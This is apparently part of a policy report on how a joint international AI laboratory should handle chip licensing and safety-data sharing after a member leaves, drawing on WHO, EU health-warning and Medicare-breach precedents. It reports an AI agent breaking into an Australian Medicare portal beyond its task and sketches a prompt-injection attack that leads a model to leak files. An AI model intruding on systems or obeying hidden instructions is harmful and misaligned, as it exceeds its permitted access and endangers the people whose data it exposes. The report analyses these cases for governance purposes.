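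Checking a chip's location doesn't switch it off, but a supplier could make updates or support depend on the result. Other proposals would require a chip to receive a new digital licence every few weeks to keep working. Norland would then depend on the supplier to run even the hardware in its own building. The laboratory might welcome this, because it would make seizing the machines pointless. But the supplier's government could use the licences against the laboratory, or against a member that had followed all the rules.

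Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its products do not and should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose them, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable. Both concerns apply to a joint laboratory. If thieves or a rival state obtained the licensing keys, they could stop every member's machines at once.

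If the laboratory used such controls anyway, it could divide the power to issue licences among several members, as with the key to encrypted weights, so that no single government could switch off Norland's machines. The laboratory could also issue licences in advance for the whole run-off period. This would protect Norland's machine time from later disputes, but the laboratory could no longer stop Norland quickly if Norland misused the chips. These arrangements would work only if the manufacturer gave up its own power to block the chips, which its government might not allow.

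The founders can at least decide who pays when a supplier's government prevents a promise from being kept. In Norland's account, a year of machine time is worth €725 million, including depreciation and running costs. The treaty could require the government that imposed the ban to pay this amount, and let the laboratory deduct it from that government's share of the data centres. The F-35 memorandum required less of the United States, which had only to use its "best efforts" to support the remaining partners' aircraft if it withdrew.

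## Safety data after a member leaves

A joint AI laboratory and its former members should have a duty to keep warning each other about dangerous flaws in the laboratory's models after any exit, including an expulsion. The argument for sharing other safety data is weaker, because some of it would help an attacker, and because the remaining members pay for most of the work that produces it.

The founders would have to write into the treaty a duty to warn about flaws found after a member leaves, because a clause on acquired rights like ESA's can't cover those warnings.

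### What each kind of safety data does

Suppose Norland's ministries still use the laboratory's second model after Norland leaves. A week later, the laboratory finds that a phrase hidden in a document can make the model send confidential files to a stranger. The laboratory can send a warning to stop letting the model read outside documents, and it soon has a filter that blocks the attack. It also has the phrase itself, test results showing how often the attack works, and a report that someone has used the attack against a member's tax office.

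| Safety data | Should Norland receive it? | What must Norland return or keep secret? | What should Norland still supply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent warnings and fixes | Always | Secret until the laboratory publishes them | Warnings about any flaw it finds in the laboratory's models |
| Test results | For models it still uses | Keeps old results, but not dangerous details | Its own results for those models |
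| Incident reports | In full if it is a victim, otherwise a summary | Protects other victims' names and data | Reports of incidents involving those models |
| Attack details | Only to repair its own systems | Deletes or returns the rest and keeps it secret | Details of its own discoveries, sent privately |

Norland can act on the warning without knowing the phrase. The filter is riskier to share, because engineers may be able to work out the attack from it, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes. The laboratory should therefore send a fix to every user at the same time, so that nobody can spend weeks attacking users who don't have it yet.

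Repairing some flaws requires further training, which produces new weights. If Norland has only hosted access, the laboratory can itself replace the model. If Norland has a copy, the laboratory should supply the repair without its other recent improvements, where the two can be separated, so that a right to safety fixes does not become a right to every new model.

Norland needs test results for the second model but has no comparable claim to those for the third, which it doesn't use. Without current results, a regulator might not let doctors in Norland's hospitals rely on the second model, even though it would still run. Similarly, British airports receive the EGNOS signal but can't use it for landings.

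As with weights, a promise to return or delete attack details offers little protection, so a duty of secrecy that outlasts membership matters more. That duty should end for each flaw once its details are public. Otherwise, Norland's scientists could break the rules by discussing something anyone can read.

### The intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal

Non-members need safety warnings too, as Australia found in 2026. An OpenAI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching public medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released in November.

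| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
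| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, which explains some of the delay in the first 54 days. The delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the vulnerability but Australia did not, and other attackers could have used it during that time.

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

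Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after it arrived. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within a day of documenting it, Services Australia would have received the email by mid-August, but its staff might still have missed it. A duty to warn therefore needs named contacts who answer at any hour. The laboratory also has to look for incidents, because it can't report one that it hasn't noticed.

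### Britain and the EU's health warnings

The EU's Early Warning and Response System (EWRS) lets governments alert each other to epidemics and other health threats. Under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Britain must request access in writing for each threat, and the EU may refuse. If the EU agrees, Britain must share any information it has that could help coordinate the response.

The agreement also requires Britain and the EU to inform each other of a serious health threat that spreads between them or is likely to, and to endeavour to do so in good time. The EU must do this even if it refuses Britain access to the system. Without this duty, the right to request access would be much less useful, because Britain can't request access over a threat it doesn't know about.

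"In good time" is vague, but Britain's own rules require its public health agencies to notify the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) of a serious threat within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. According to the UK government's *UK Focal Point communications protocol on serious cross-border threats to health*, UKHSA handles all communication with the EU on such threats and can be reached day and night. This is much more than Services Australia provided with its inbox.

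The EU gave Britain emergency access almost at once, letting it use the EWRS for COVID-19 from 1 January 2021, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. Routine cooperation took longer. UKHSA and the EU's disease-control agency signed a memorandum in December 2021 but did not agree on a plan to carry it out until July 2024.

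In March 2025 the two agencies signed a data-sharing agreement that gave Britain greater access to EpiPulse, the European portal for infectious disease data, according to the Cabinet Office's *Trade and Cooperation Agreement implementation report, 2023-2024* (2025). Britain was the first third country to sign such an agreement, and has used the portal to share information about clusters of disease in travellers (UKHSA, 2025). It had waited more than four years for fuller access to the ordinary data that helps scientists spot an emergency early. Norland would risk a similar delay if its treaty guaranteed warnings but left test results to later negotiations.

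### The United States leaves the World Health Organization

The United States gave the World Health Organization (WHO) a year's notice in January 2025. On 22 January 2026 it announced that its withdrawal was complete. It had stopped funding WHO and withdrawn its staff, and it planned only limited coordination afterwards, according to the US health department's statement *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026).

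A month later, American scientists were helping WHO choose strains for the next flu vaccine. WHO's flu network collects data from more than 130 countries and sends virus samples to seven large laboratories, including one at the CDC, the American disease-control agency. NPR (2026) reported that the CDC joined the February strain-selection meeting remotely and shared its data. The American government said that taking part did not change its position on leaving.

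The loss of American money disrupted the network more than the formal exit did. WHO pays to ship the samples, and shipments fell in 2025 when the funding stopped. They recovered after laboratories made an extra effort and many rich countries paid for their own shipping. Dan Jernigan, a former CDC official, told NPR that the recovery did not mean things were back to normal. He also worried that American scientists would have less influence if they were not present. That did not happen in February, when WHO chose a variant that had caused a surge in the United States and elsewhere.

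The United States also left WHO with unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* puts the debt at $260 million, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts it at $278 million. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but the United States joined in 1948 on condition that it could leave on a year's notice. Congress also required the country to first meet its financial obligations for the current fiscal year, but the State Department refused to pay before the withdrawal.

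WHO's executive board avoided the question of the US withdrawal in February 2026, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May, a committee of member states agreed to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if the country's dues remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) that WHO still regarded the United States as a member.

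Losing a vote is a weak penalty for a government that says it has already left. Even if WHO recovers the dues, it can't make the United States resume its voluntary contributions. These averaged about $570 million a year, compared with $111 million in dues, according to Fortune (2026).

The United States and WHO kept sharing flu data during their dispute because both needed it. The United States wanted a vaccine that matched the viruses infecting Americans, and WHO wanted the CDC's data and expertise. An AI laboratory can't rely on shared interests to the same extent. A government gains little by hiding a flu strain from its neighbours, but it could use a secret flaw in a rival's AI model to spy on that rival.

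### What governments share about AI now

Current arrangements for sharing AI safety data are mostly voluntary. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent in Seoul on cooperation between their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments. The signatories planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor incidents. The statement doesn't oblige them to share, so a government can stop sharing without formally withdrawing.

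Australia signed the statement, but signing did not get its institute an early warning about the Medicare incident. The incident began at a private company, which contacted the affected agency directly. A joint laboratory could do better because it would have its own incident records and could send warnings without waiting for a company or national institute to pass them on.

In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. Two rivals can therefore agree to exchange warnings without belonging to the same laboratory, which makes it harder to argue that a former member should receive no warnings. But a channel is useful only if both governments agree which incidents to report and how quickly. If either government can stop using the channel without notice, it may also fail during a political crisis, when a misunderstood AI incident would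 be most dangerous.

### Why the duty should survive exit

Norland's exit would not make its hospitals safer or its copy of the second model less vulnerable. If the laboratory already knows about a flaw, warning Norland would be a very small burden compared with the damage the flaw could do. The people at risk also had no part in the dispute that led Norland to leave.

The remaining members would benefit too. Someone who took over Norland's model could use it to attack computers in other countries, or to steal files that those countries had shared with Norland. Norland would also find flaws in the model itself, because its ministries use it in their own language and on their own records. If Norland had no duty to report these flaws, the laboratory might learn of them only after an attack.

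The duty should cover a former member as long as it uses one of the laboratory's models. It should also cover any country the laboratory knows to be in immediate danger, whether or not it was ever a member. Australia would have had a strong claim to a warning about its own server, but not to OpenAI's general test results.

A 24-hour limit for a first warning, like the one for British health agencies, seems reasonable. The limit should start when the laboratory has good evidence of a serious flaw, since a full investigation could take weeks. The laboratory could at first report only which system is at risk and what to switch off, and send the details later.

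### Leaks and secret uses

Sending safety warnings to more recipients creates more chances for a leak. An official in Norland could sell a warning to criminals, or the government could use it against another country before the laboratory had a fix. The danger is greatest if Norland left after a security breach, since the remaining members would already have reason to distrust it.

*Tiered disclosure* reduces this risk by giving each recipient only what it needs to protect itself. Norland's contact office would receive the warning and its engineers would receive the fix, but only the people repairing a particular system would receive the details of an attack on it. Britain and the EU make a similar distinction between classified information and health warnings. The preamble to the *EU - United Kingdom Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2020) refers to a separate agreement that lets them exchange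 classified information under agreed security rules, but health warnings do not have to wait for such rules.

Tiered disclosure works less well when a flaw has no fix. Suppose the laboratory finds a way to remove the second model's safeguards from any copy of its weights using few resources. Even a short warning could lead Norland's engineers to look for the method. The laboratory could still tell Norland to tighten security around its copy without explaining why, but it would have to accept some risk.

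Members' intelligence services might also ask the laboratory to keep a flaw secret so that they could use it against Norland. The treaty should not let a single government block a warning on national security grounds. It could allow a short delay if an independent panel found that an immediate warning would put more people in danger. But the panel could do little if a government discovered a flaw by itself and did not tell the laboratory.

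### Free riding

If former members receive warnings for free, a government could leave and let others pay for the testing. WHO's experience makes this a serious concern. The United States stopped paying WHO but still took part in choosing flu strains for vaccines, while WHO cut its budget by 21% and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, according to Health Policy Watch.

The temptation to leave and still get safety warnings for free should be smaller at a laboratory whose main product is a model. Norland would still lose its vote, its claim to new models and, in time, its machine time, and few governments would give these up just to avoid paying for warnings.

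The laboratory could charge for the more expensive data. If it cost €200 million a year to test the models that Norland still used, Norland could pay 10%, or €20 million, for the full results. Norland might decide, as Britain did with EGNOS, that the service was not worth the price. It should still receive urgent warnings, because a flaw would be just as dangerous to its citizens and neighbours whether or not it paid.

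Norland could also offer its own data as part of its contribution. Under *reciprocity*, it would receive full test results only while it supplied its own, much as Britain must contribute to the EWRS when it has access. Agreeing on a fair exchange in advance can be difficult. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but in May 2026 they extended talks on its annex on sharing disease samples and the benefits from them, according to WHO.

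### Leverage

Some members might want to withhold warnings until Norland paid its debts or released the laboratory's chips. This would probably put pressure on Norland, and members would lose that leverage if the treaty forbade it. But if a hospital's records were stolen because the laboratory had withheld a warning over an unpaid debt, patients would suffer for their government's decision. Norland could also respond by withholding its own warnings, which would put the other members' hospitals at risk.

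The laboratory could also put pressure on Norland by withholding the refund for Norland's share of the data centres or suspending Norland's access to new test results. These measures would have more effect than WHO's suspension of a vote that the American government says it no longer wants. If Norland stopped supplying data, the laboratory could stop sending it routine results but continue to send urgent warnings.

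### Liability for warnings

The laboratory could also worry about lawsuits. If it sent a false alarm and Norland shut down a hospital system for two days, Norland might demand compensation. If the laboratory missed a flaw, Norland might argue that the duty to warn included a promise to find it. A company or a member might delay an incident report because a victim could use it as an admission of fault.

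The treaty could protect anyone who sends a warning in good faith, even if the warning turns out to be wrong. It should not protect someone who knows about a serious flaw and stays silent. It could also bar victims from using the warning as evidence of fault, but they could still use server records and other evidence. Aviation has a similar rule for accident investigations, which are meant to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame.

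If the laboratory were fully protected from the consequences of false alarms, it might send a warning about every minor fault, and Norland's staff might stop reading the warnings. The treaty could limit the 24-hour duty to flaws that could cause serious harm and put the rest in a weekly report. An independent reviewer could then check both the warnings the laboratory sent and the flaws it decided could wait.
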